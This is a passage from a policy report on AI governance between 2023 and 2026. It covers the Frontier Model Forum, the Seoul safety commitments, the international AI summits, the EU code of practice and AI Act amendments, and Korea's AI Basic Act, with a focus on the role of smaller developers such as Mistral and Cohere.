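Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of September 2026, the news list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no new members since then, which leaves six, all American.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules are looser than they were at its launch. The launch announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those exceeding the most advanced existing ones, a test that few companies could pass at any one time. Under the current definition, in the Forum's *Our mission*, a model has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer whose best model is nine months behind the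 leaders' would normally qualify, but one 15 months behind would not.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, members must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models endanger public safety, publish guidelines for evaluating the risks, and show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release. They must help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a safety body, but they require a company to accept much of the founders' view of the danger before it can take part. It is unclear whether Cohere or Mistral ever wanted to join.

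The members fund the Forum and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it comments on drafts from the American agency that writes technical standards, and it testified to a congressional committee in June 2026. Its work also has a commercial side. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about Chinese competitors that train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports a safety reason for this, which is that copied models may lack the originals' safeguards. It also reports that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit.

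### What Cohere said about regulation in 2023

In 2023 Gomez was asking for rules. In July he told Axios' *What they're saying* that he wanted "clear guardrails and guidelines" because regulation was so fuzzy, and that people should have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine. After Cohere joined the White House commitments in September, he told Axios he was glad the government had acted before AI was in wide use. He said the most useful regulation for Cohere would be guidance on the safeguards needed for particular uses, such as medicine or law, because customers in those fields hesitated to buy until they knew what the rules required. Mistral was also asking the EU to regulate uses, but mainly so that its models would not be subject to duties.

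He did not object in either interview to the largest developers' part in the commitments. Cohere raised the objection a few weeks later in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a paper it sent to the Senate on 22 October. The paper called stoking existential fear a distraction, and arguably "a convenient distraction for incumbents". Cohere asked for sector-specific rules, with compliance duties proportionate to a company's scale and sophistication. It also wanted public bodies to buy from newer AI companies and disclose the extent to which they did, and it asked for tax credits for businesses that bought from such companies.

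Cohere presented the public-sector measures as a protection against regulatory capture. They would give Cohere revenue to help it comply with rules, but would do little to change who drafts them. The paper was less hostile to oversight than its remarks on existential fear suggest. It said that regulators might formally evaluate models once the methods were mature, and noted that Cohere had signed both the White House commitments and Canada's voluntary code. By the end of 2023, then, Cohere already believed that incumbents gain from fear of AI, and it later went further by demanding that the largest developers not write the rules.

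### The Seoul commitments

In September 2023 companies began to publish policies stating which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what they would do about it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published first, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, on 21 May, the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul by announcing that 16 companies had promised to publish similar policies.

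The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the clearest case of the largest developers' practices becoming an international reference point. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed them as a step towards wider use of practices like OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each signatory promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what safeguards would keep the model below them. If no safeguards could keep the model below the thresholds, the signatory would not develop or release it. For example, a company might decide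 that a model must never give a biology student substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The company would test the model for that ability and, if the model had it, add filters and test again. If the filters failed, the company would have to withhold the model to keep its promise. Each signatory was to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The text let each company set its own thresholds, so Mistral did not have to adopt OpenAI's limits. The largest developers supplied the format and later, through the Frontier Model Forum, some of the guidance on filling it in. The Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework in November 2024 and one on thresholds three days before the French summit began. But METR wrote a sample framework for companies not yet at the frontier, so a smaller developer did not have to rely on the Forum's advice.

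The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders could sign the commitments and argue that they required very little of it. This may be one reason so many different companies accepted the same text. Seven of the 16 signatories were based outside the United States. The table shows what they had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

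| Signatory | Base | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Published |
| Naver | South Korea | Published |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Only for AI that runs on its devices |
| Mistral | France | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None |
| Zhipu | China | None |

Four more companies joined after the summit. Of these, the American companies Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax had not. Altogether, nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The American exceptions were Inflection and IBM, though IBM had summarised its existing practices.

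Cost is a poor explanation for Mistral's absence from the list. The company had raised over €1 billion by the deadline, roughly as much as Cohere, which did publish. The promise to publish was the easiest part of the Seoul text for outsiders to check, and Mistral had missed the deadline by at least ten months.

Publishing a framework is only weak evidence of safe practice, however, and METR says it does not endorse the documents it lists. The largest developers also have a mixed record. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of them had not given it that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train or release a new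 model without sufficient safety measures. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, attributes this to competitive pressure. The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach if it publicly explains why, so Anthropic may have complied with its wording, but it had weakened the promise that made such policies a real constraint.

In his statement for the summit, Gomez said he was encouraged that Britain and the industry were paying more attention to misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight. The commitments he had signed, however, concern severe risks and do not contain the words "bias" or "misinformation".

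### From Bletchley to Delhi

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, describes a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's practical effects in Delhi. The shift began early, in Seoul, where ten national leaders and the European Union signed a declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety (reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

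France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there, mostly private and foreign money. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it gave too little attention to the risks.

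The Indian government named its February 2026 summit after AI's "impact". India's technology minister said it drew more than 500,000 visitors and $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure, Ta Nea reports. Eighty-six countries, this time including the United States as well as China, supported the closing declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). CeSIA counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration.

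Companies made a new pledge in Delhi that had little in common with the Seoul one. The signatories agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to strengthen testing of models across languages and local contexts, according to IAPP's *AI Impact Summit showcases global vision toward responsible AI*. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names Cohere and four Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large American companies.

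Testing across languages suits the Indian companies and Cohere, which was already building multilingual models in 2023. The promise to publish findings about usage again follows the largest developers' practice. Anthropic had already spent a year publishing findings on how people used Claude, and OpenAI had released a similar study of ChatGPT. Cohere can see much less of how people use its models because they run on customers' own computers.

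### Did smaller developers change the agenda?

Smaller developers had wanted less talk of catastrophe and got it, but most of the evidence suggests that governments wanted the change for their own reasons. Innovation was already a summit goal in May 2024. President Trump, whose administration opposed international rules on principle, took office three weeks before the Paris summit. In Delhi his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, which CeSIA considers part of the reason for the weak declaration. Most of the 86 countries that endorsed the text have no company like Mistral to protect. They presumably wanted the investment and access to the technology that the host was offering.

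France is the hardest case to judge. The committee that advised its government on generative AI, with Mensch and Cédric O among its members, reported in March 2024, eleven months before the Paris summit, so Mistral had a way to influence the host. Mistral certainly gained from the summit. On the eve of it, Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The €109 billion in investment he announced also included tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates, whose fund MGX later became Mistral's partner in its planned French campus. But Macron had been funding national AI "champions" since 2023, and his desire for investment was reason enough to hold a summit without Mistral suggesting it.

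By 2026 the heads of the largest developers were calling for stronger international rules than governments would accept. CeSIA quotes three of them from the days around the Delhi summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a minimum of shared international standards, and Amodei thought a global treaty with enforcement was possible. The summit produced a declaration with no obligations. This counts against the idea that the largest developers controlled the summits, though not decisively. A company risks little by calling for a treaty that the American government has already ruled out, and these companies left Delhi with no new duties.

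AI safety and governance may return to the international agenda. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, said it would work towards a global consensus on safety, and Switzerland, which will host the 2027 AI summit, wants to go back to discussing governance.

### Mensch's remarks in Delhi

Mensch spoke at the Delhi summit against the concentration of AI in a few corporations. He argued that countries must own and control their AI systems, according to Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026). The next day, 20 February, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked him in an interview about the warnings of Altman and Amodei. He called them "mostly distraction tactics" and said extreme risks were "still science fiction". He said the real danger in the near future was AI's massive influence on how people think and vote, and added that the people who talk about extreme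 risks own the tools that could exert this influence. He had already warned of an "information oligopoly" of assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, an English version of Le Monde's article, gives his words.

This position differs from accepting the safety goals while disputing who should govern. If catastrophic risk is fiction, a well-designed public regulator for it would be as pointless as one run by OpenAI. Mensch's position is also hard to reconcile with Mistral's commitment in Seoul to define which severe risks are intolerable and to withhold any model that posed them. A developer that believes what Mensch said in Delhi has little reason to write a framework for such risks. That would explain why Mistral's was missing, although Mensch has not given this as the reason.

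Mensch's concern about concentration is better supported than his claim about distraction. A few companies run the assistants that hundreds of millions of people consult, and a small bias in the answers could reach more voters than any newspaper does. But Amodei's and Altman's warnings could be right even if they had a commercial motive, and both dangers could exist at once. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a few weeks before the summit, warned of AI-made biological weapons and loss of control. It also listed AI companies as a risk, partly because they could manipulate their users, which he would be unlikely to mention if he were deliberately trying to divert attention from the subject.

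Mensch has kept to this view. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he again named concentration as a main risk. More suppliers would limit how many people any one company could sway, and open-weight models would let outsiders test for political slant. But neither remedy would address the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon.

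## 2025 and 2026: the EU code of practice and the campaign to delay the AI Act

While the AI summits were producing non-binding declarations, the European Union was turning the kind of promise companies had made in Seoul into a way to comply with a law. Article 55 of the AI Act states developers' duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms, without specifying which tests to run or how soon to report an incident. The code of practice specifies both, so anyone who influenced the code could influence what a developer has to do in practice.

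### How the code came about

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 outside experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants commented on it in plenary sessions and workshops, Euronews (2025) reported. The experts ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards and company governance. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired those last three. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

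Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate "provider workshops", which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions alongside the working groups as a source of feedback. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission gave privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker text. The American government also wrote to the Commission to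 object to the code.

In June the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to Euronews, the complaint alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting.

When it launched the process, the Commission had defended the workshops by saying that model developers would attend because the code was mainly addressed to them, and that it would share the minutes with all participants. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described it as "co-designed" by those working in AI (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Consulting the companies that will have to run the tests is reasonable, and minutes let others see what those companies said in the workshops. But Tech Policy Press objected to the companies' contact with officials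 outside the workshops, which the minutes don't record.

The workshops were open to all model developers, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha as well as Google. Publishers, campaigners and the small businesses that build on other companies' models were left out. The code is therefore a poor example of American companies writing rules without their foreign competitors, although Google could spare more people than Aleph Alpha to study the three drafts.

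There is better evidence that the text changed in industry's favour. Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the code was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The final text is a little stricter than they suggest. Developers must list possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves which of these are systemic. Every developer must treat four other risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

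The code's compulsory list of risks is close to the largest developers' view of what is dangerous. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had wanted more attention to bias and misinformation, but the code lets a developer conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of bias. The list better reflects the concerns of Arthur Mensch of Mistral, at least on paper. He considers AI's influence on how people think and vote the most real danger, and the list includes manipulation.

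### The safety and security chapter

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which in practice usually means those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that starts before release and continues afterwards.

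A developer begins by writing a safety framework. It defines tiers of risk, says what safeguards each tier will require, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before putting it on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, equates this document with the frameworks that the largest developers already had under another name. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore adapt an existing document, while Mistral, which had published none, had to write a new one if one of its models was covered.

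The developer next identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each one. For a cyberattack, a scenario might be that a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a water company's control system. The developer gathers evidence from research, past incidents and forecasts, tests the model's hacking ability, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. During training it also runs lighter, often automated tests at preset points, for example each time computation doubles. It compares the result with its tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, and it may go ahead only once the risk is acceptable.

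AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) highlights the developer's duties to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to its own tests, and to publish summaries of the safety documents where this is needed to control the risk. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

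The security rules are meant to prevent outsiders or the company's own staff from stealing a model's weights, the settings it learned in training. They suit open-weight developers fairly well, because the duty ends when a developer publishes the weights, and a model is exempt from the start if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download. A company in Mistral's position, behind both the leaders and the best open Chinese models, could often use this exemption.

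After releasing a model, the developer must keep monitoring it for problems and report serious incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the reporting deadlines, which are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

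### What makes the duties lighter

The chapter has one form of relief based on company size and another based on the model. On company size, Samwald and colleagues write that simplified compliance "should be possible" for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, a category just above them, and that such companies may be exempt from some reporting. They state this only as a principle and do not list the exemptions. The relief covers few companies, because small firms can rarely afford to train a model above the threshold.

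The relief for "similarly safe or safer" models is more useful. If a developer can show that its new model is no riskier than a reference model that has already been through the full assessment or was on the market before the code, it can skip the outside evaluation and some of the publications. The new model must do no better than the reference model on simple tests related to the risk, and must not differ in any other important way that would make it more dangerous. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes this and the only other exemption from outside evaluation, which applies when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

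In principle this relief suits smaller developers, since their models are usually less capable than the leaders', but to use it a developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison. A developer automatically meets this condition for its own models, but Mistral can't inspect GPT-6. The relief is therefore most valuable to a company that releases a new version every few months and can compare it with the last one. A newcomer whose first large model crosses the threshold has no earlier model of its own, so it would have to find a suitable open-weight model or do the full assessment. A rule that let the AI Office make the comparison, using the confidential reports it already holds, would remove most of this disadvantage without reducing safety.

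### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies that had signed the whole code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among them. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, did not sign either.

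Signing the code has advantages. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it has to devise its own way to prove that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so Mistral and Cohere can regularly discuss it with OpenAI.

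In April 2026 the European Commission's official page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 28 full signatories, including Cohere and Black Forest Labs. By September it listed 21, with eight firms removed and one added. The Commission does not explain the removals on the page, but the eight were obscure firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and some may never have trained a general-purpose model. All the better-known smaller developers remained on the list.

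Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed the code, while Meta, which is far richer than all of them together, did not. This is some evidence against capture, since a code meant to raise competitors' costs should appeal to the richest companies and put off smaller ones. But it is weaker evidence than it seems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing the safety chapter is optional for developers that have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one. A small company below the threshold that signs it anyway takes on little extra work and gets something to show its customers. Mistral's signature is more informative, because one of its models has probably crossed the threshold.

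### Why Mistral signed the code and asked for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, Mistral, ASML, Airbus and other organisations, more than 45 in all, asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to suspend the Act for two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for the most powerful models, due to apply a month later, and the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, mostly due in August 2026. High-risk systems are those that companies use in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or medical devices. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment and hold back European champions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which counted 44 chief executives.

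A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there would be no pause. That largely explains why Mistral signed the code even though it had lobbied for a delay. The duties on general models were still going to apply on 2 August, and the code was the easiest way to meet them.

Mistral also had different interests in the two sets of rules. It sells to banks, manufacturers and public bodies, which have reason to prefer a supplier that has signed an official code. Those customers would have to do much of the work under the high-risk rules, and a bank that is unsure what the rules require may put off buying AI, so delaying them helps Mistral sell too. The letter's complaint about unclear rules was also stronger for high-risk systems, where the technical standards were late, than for general models, where the code was about to supply the missing detail.

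A two-year pause for the most powerful models would have freed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from more duties than Mistral, because they had more models above the threshold. The letter was therefore not a defence of small developers. The French, German and Italian plan would have given the three larger firms the same relief in 2023. Meta would also have gained from the pause, without having to defend its refusal to sign the code of practice.

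### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's reply, the Commission proposed its own delay in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied once technical standards were available, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

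| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
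| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | (new) | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | no change |

The signatories of the July letter asked for a two-year delay. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and nothing for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on such models. Articles 53 and 55, which contain those duties, are unchanged. Machinery makers did better than AI developers, because AI in their machines will come under the EU's machinery law instead of the Act's full high-risk rules.

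Until July 2026 the Commission could adopt a formal act giving a code of practice general validity throughout the EU. A little-noticed change in the new regulation removes that power because, according to its preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. The change is a safeguard for anyone worried about the largest developers' influence on the code, because the code remains one of several ways to comply and a smaller developer can try to prove that a different method is just as safe.

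The Omnibus also gave small mid-caps several reliefs that had been available only to smaller companies. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either annual revenue of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, scale their quality management to their size, and get priority in a new EU-level sandbox. Authorities must also consider their economic viability when setting penalties. The stated aim was to reduce the jump in duties when a company outgrows the small-business category.

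Hardly any of these reliefs help the companies that have argued most loudly about general models. Mistral had about 1,000 employees by May 2026, and Cohere's revenue and assets are both above the limits. A growing company loses the status only after two years in a row over the limits, so Mistral may have kept it for a while. Black Forest Labs is more likely to benefit in the long term, if estimates of its revenue are right. But the reliefs apply to AI systems, mostly high-risk ones, and these companies' main legal exposure comes from their models.

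The fines show how uneven the result is. Take a small mid-cap with €100 million in revenue. The limits below come from the Act as amended:

| Breach | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| Most rules for AI systems, including the marking of AI-made content | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is lower for a small mid-cap | €3 million |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €15 million |
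| Banned practices | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | €35 million |

The company could face a fine five times higher for failing to document its model than for failing to mark the pictures the model makes. The new ban on sexual images carries the heaviest fine and matters most to image-model developers such as Black Forest Labs. It applies even to a system not designed to make such images, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them with it and it lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble says that which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system, and it mentions open-source releases. This gives open-weight developers some flexibility but does not exempt them from the ban.

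Lobbying for small companies was not always independent of large ones. ACT, which represents small app developers, welcomed the Omnibus in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) for addressing several of its members' concerns about disproportionate duties for high-risk systems. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. The relief may well be good for small firms, but the delay that came with it applied to companies of every size, including Apple.

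### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little about a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. These powers apply first to models released after 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

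This timetable happens to favor developers that replace their models less often. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replace their main models so often that the ones they now sell are all recent. Mistral Large 2, the European model that most likely crossed the threshold, dates from July 2024, so the Commission can't enforce the stricter duties on it for another eight months. Mistral Large 3 is newer, but it may have been trained with too little computation for those duties to apply.

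In the first four months, the Commission appears not to have fined any developer of a general model or opened a public case against one. We can't conclude much from this yet, because investigations take longer than four months and the AI Office may be getting what it wants through private requests, particularly to signatories. Without decisions, nobody can say whether it will treat Mistral more gently than OpenAI, or how much evidence it will want from a company that has not signed the code.

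The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including ChatGPT and Mistral's assistant. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this wider role among the eight changes companies should address first. The AI Office can inspect premises, order explanations, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue until a company cooperates. A single regulator saves both small developers and OpenAI from dealing with 27 national ones. But one office now makes most of the decisions, and it will depend heavily on information from the companies it supervises. Under the regulation, the office should have adequate staff and money, subject to the EU's budget.

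### The appeal by Mistral and six industrial firms

On 5 May 2026, two days before the deal on the Omnibus, newspapers in eight countries published an article by Mensch and six other chief executives, from Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens (reproduced in ASML, 2026). The companies put their combined revenue at €417 billion, of which Mistral earned roughly a thousandth. ASML also had a direct interest in Mistral's success because it had invested €1.3 billion in the company in September 2025.

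The article complains of "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules" and says that Europe is still debating regulation while others build. Its requests would help different companies:

| Request | Who would gain most |
|---|---|
| Simpler digital rules, with "agile guardrails" in place of detailed requirements | Every company that sells in the EU, American ones included |
| Freedom to agree contracts on industrial data without overlapping rules | Industrial firms, and any AI supplier that works with them |
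| Looser competition and merger rules | Companies large enough to buy others |
| A single European market for savings and investment | Growing companies that need European capital, such as Mistral |
| Public support for flagship projects, trusted technology and European innovation | European suppliers, large and small |
| A permanent forum for business and political leaders | The companies that have a seat |

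Only the requests on capital and on support for European technology would give a smaller European developer an advantage over the American leaders. Simpler rules would save OpenAI as much work as they would save Mistral, and perhaps more, since OpenAI has more products. Looser merger rules could help Mistral buy other start-ups, but could also help a larger company buy Mistral. The article contains no request for duties that vary with a developer's size, or for changes to the code that would help companies behind the leaders, though one would expect these requests from a company whose main fear was that its largest competitors were writing the rules.

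The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* describes how the seven companies got their forum, the European Tech Creators, which gives them regular access to von der Leyen. They had met her in late April, about a week before the EU's institutions moved towards the deal on the Omnibus. The meeting can't explain much of the outcome, though its timing looks suspicious. In November, the Commission had already proposed the two final dates for high-risk systems, and The Next Web notes that Germany was separately pressing for lighter rules.

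In 2025, campaigners objected that a few large companies met the code's drafters separately from everyone else. A year later, Mistral belonged to a group of seven that could take its requests to the head of the Commission. Black Forest Labs and most other European AI companies did not have that access. Guillaume Faury of Airbus said the group was lobbying "for successful Europe". The largest American developers could defend their own meetings with the White House similarly.

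A year earlier, Mensch had played down worries about overregulation. He told a telecoms conference in Barcelona in March 2025 that the biggest obstacle was the fragmented European market, according to Mobile World Live (2025). One difficulty was that each country has several telecoms operators, which complicates any large deployment of AI. Börje Ekholm of Ericsson later said on behalf of the European Tech Creators that fragmentation gave no company the scale to compete. The Next Web reports, using figures the telecoms industry has long cited, that Europe has more than 100 operators and that the average one has five million customers, while its Chinese counterpart has 450 million.

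The 2026 article still mentions fragmentation, so Mensch had not abandoned his earlier view. But it gives much more space to rules, and its tone is hard to reconcile with his sworn testimony to the French parliament that same month, when he called the burden of compliance bearable. This is probably because he signed a joint text. Siemens and Airbus build AI into machines and aircraft and face more product rules than Mistral does, and Mistral wants them as customers.

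Others doubted that lighter rules would help Europe much. The Stack quotes David Soldani of the telecoms company Rakuten Mobile, who argued that Europe had missed its chance in computing platforms, not in applications. Daniel Keiper-Knorr, a partner at the venture capital firm Speedinvest, thought a united capital market would achieve more than any grant or subsidy. Mistral's history supports his view. By Mensch's account, the company took American money because European money was lacking, and amending the AI Act would not have fixed that shortage.

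## 2023 to 2026: domestic developers and national rules in Korea, Japan, India and Canada

While the European Union debated its AI Act, four countries with their own AI companies ended up with lighter rules. South Korea passed a binding law with small fines, Japan passed one with no penalties, and India published guidelines. Canada drafted a stricter law that never reached a final vote, and its government later agreed to become a part-owner of Cohere.

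### What Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first AI law covering every industry to come fully into force. Sangchul Park, a law professor in Seoul, works with the presidential council on AI strategy and has long argued against copying the EU, so he writes partly as a participant.

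The Act covers three kinds of AI. Companies that provide generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. "High-impact" AI is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of ten listed areas, such as hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear power. Its providers must manage the risks, explain the results, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records. Developers of very large systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

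A system counts as very large only if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and can affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a broad scale. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also lists these three conditions. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Park writes that no Korean model reached it in early 2026 and that only a few American ones probably did, such as xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet the ministry said in January that no model in the world met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Either it doubted such estimates or it thought these models failed one of the other two tests. The second explanation would be odd, since the models were close to the best available when they came out.

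Korean developers may not stay below the threshold for long, because the government is giving them chips. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that each company in the national model programme had about 735 Nvidia B200 chips from the state, up from 500. He thought 10,000 would be enough to match Anthropic's Mythos, as reported in 세계일보's *한국, 독자 AI로 세계 2강 도전…'모두의 AI'로 판 키운다*. If each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves a third of that in practice, 735 chips would need almost six years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 would need about five months. The 735 chips would pass the EU's threshold in seven months.

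The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry normally orders a company to correct the problem before imposing a fine. The maximum is 3% of revenue for a startup with sales of 1 billion won, but 0.003% for a company with sales of 1 trillion won. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, considers the sum meaningless to most medium and large companies and contrasts it with the EU's maximum of €35 million.

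For at least a year from January 2026, the ministry will not investigate or fine companies, except in serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. In its documents, the ministry describes the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*.

### Who shaped the Korean law

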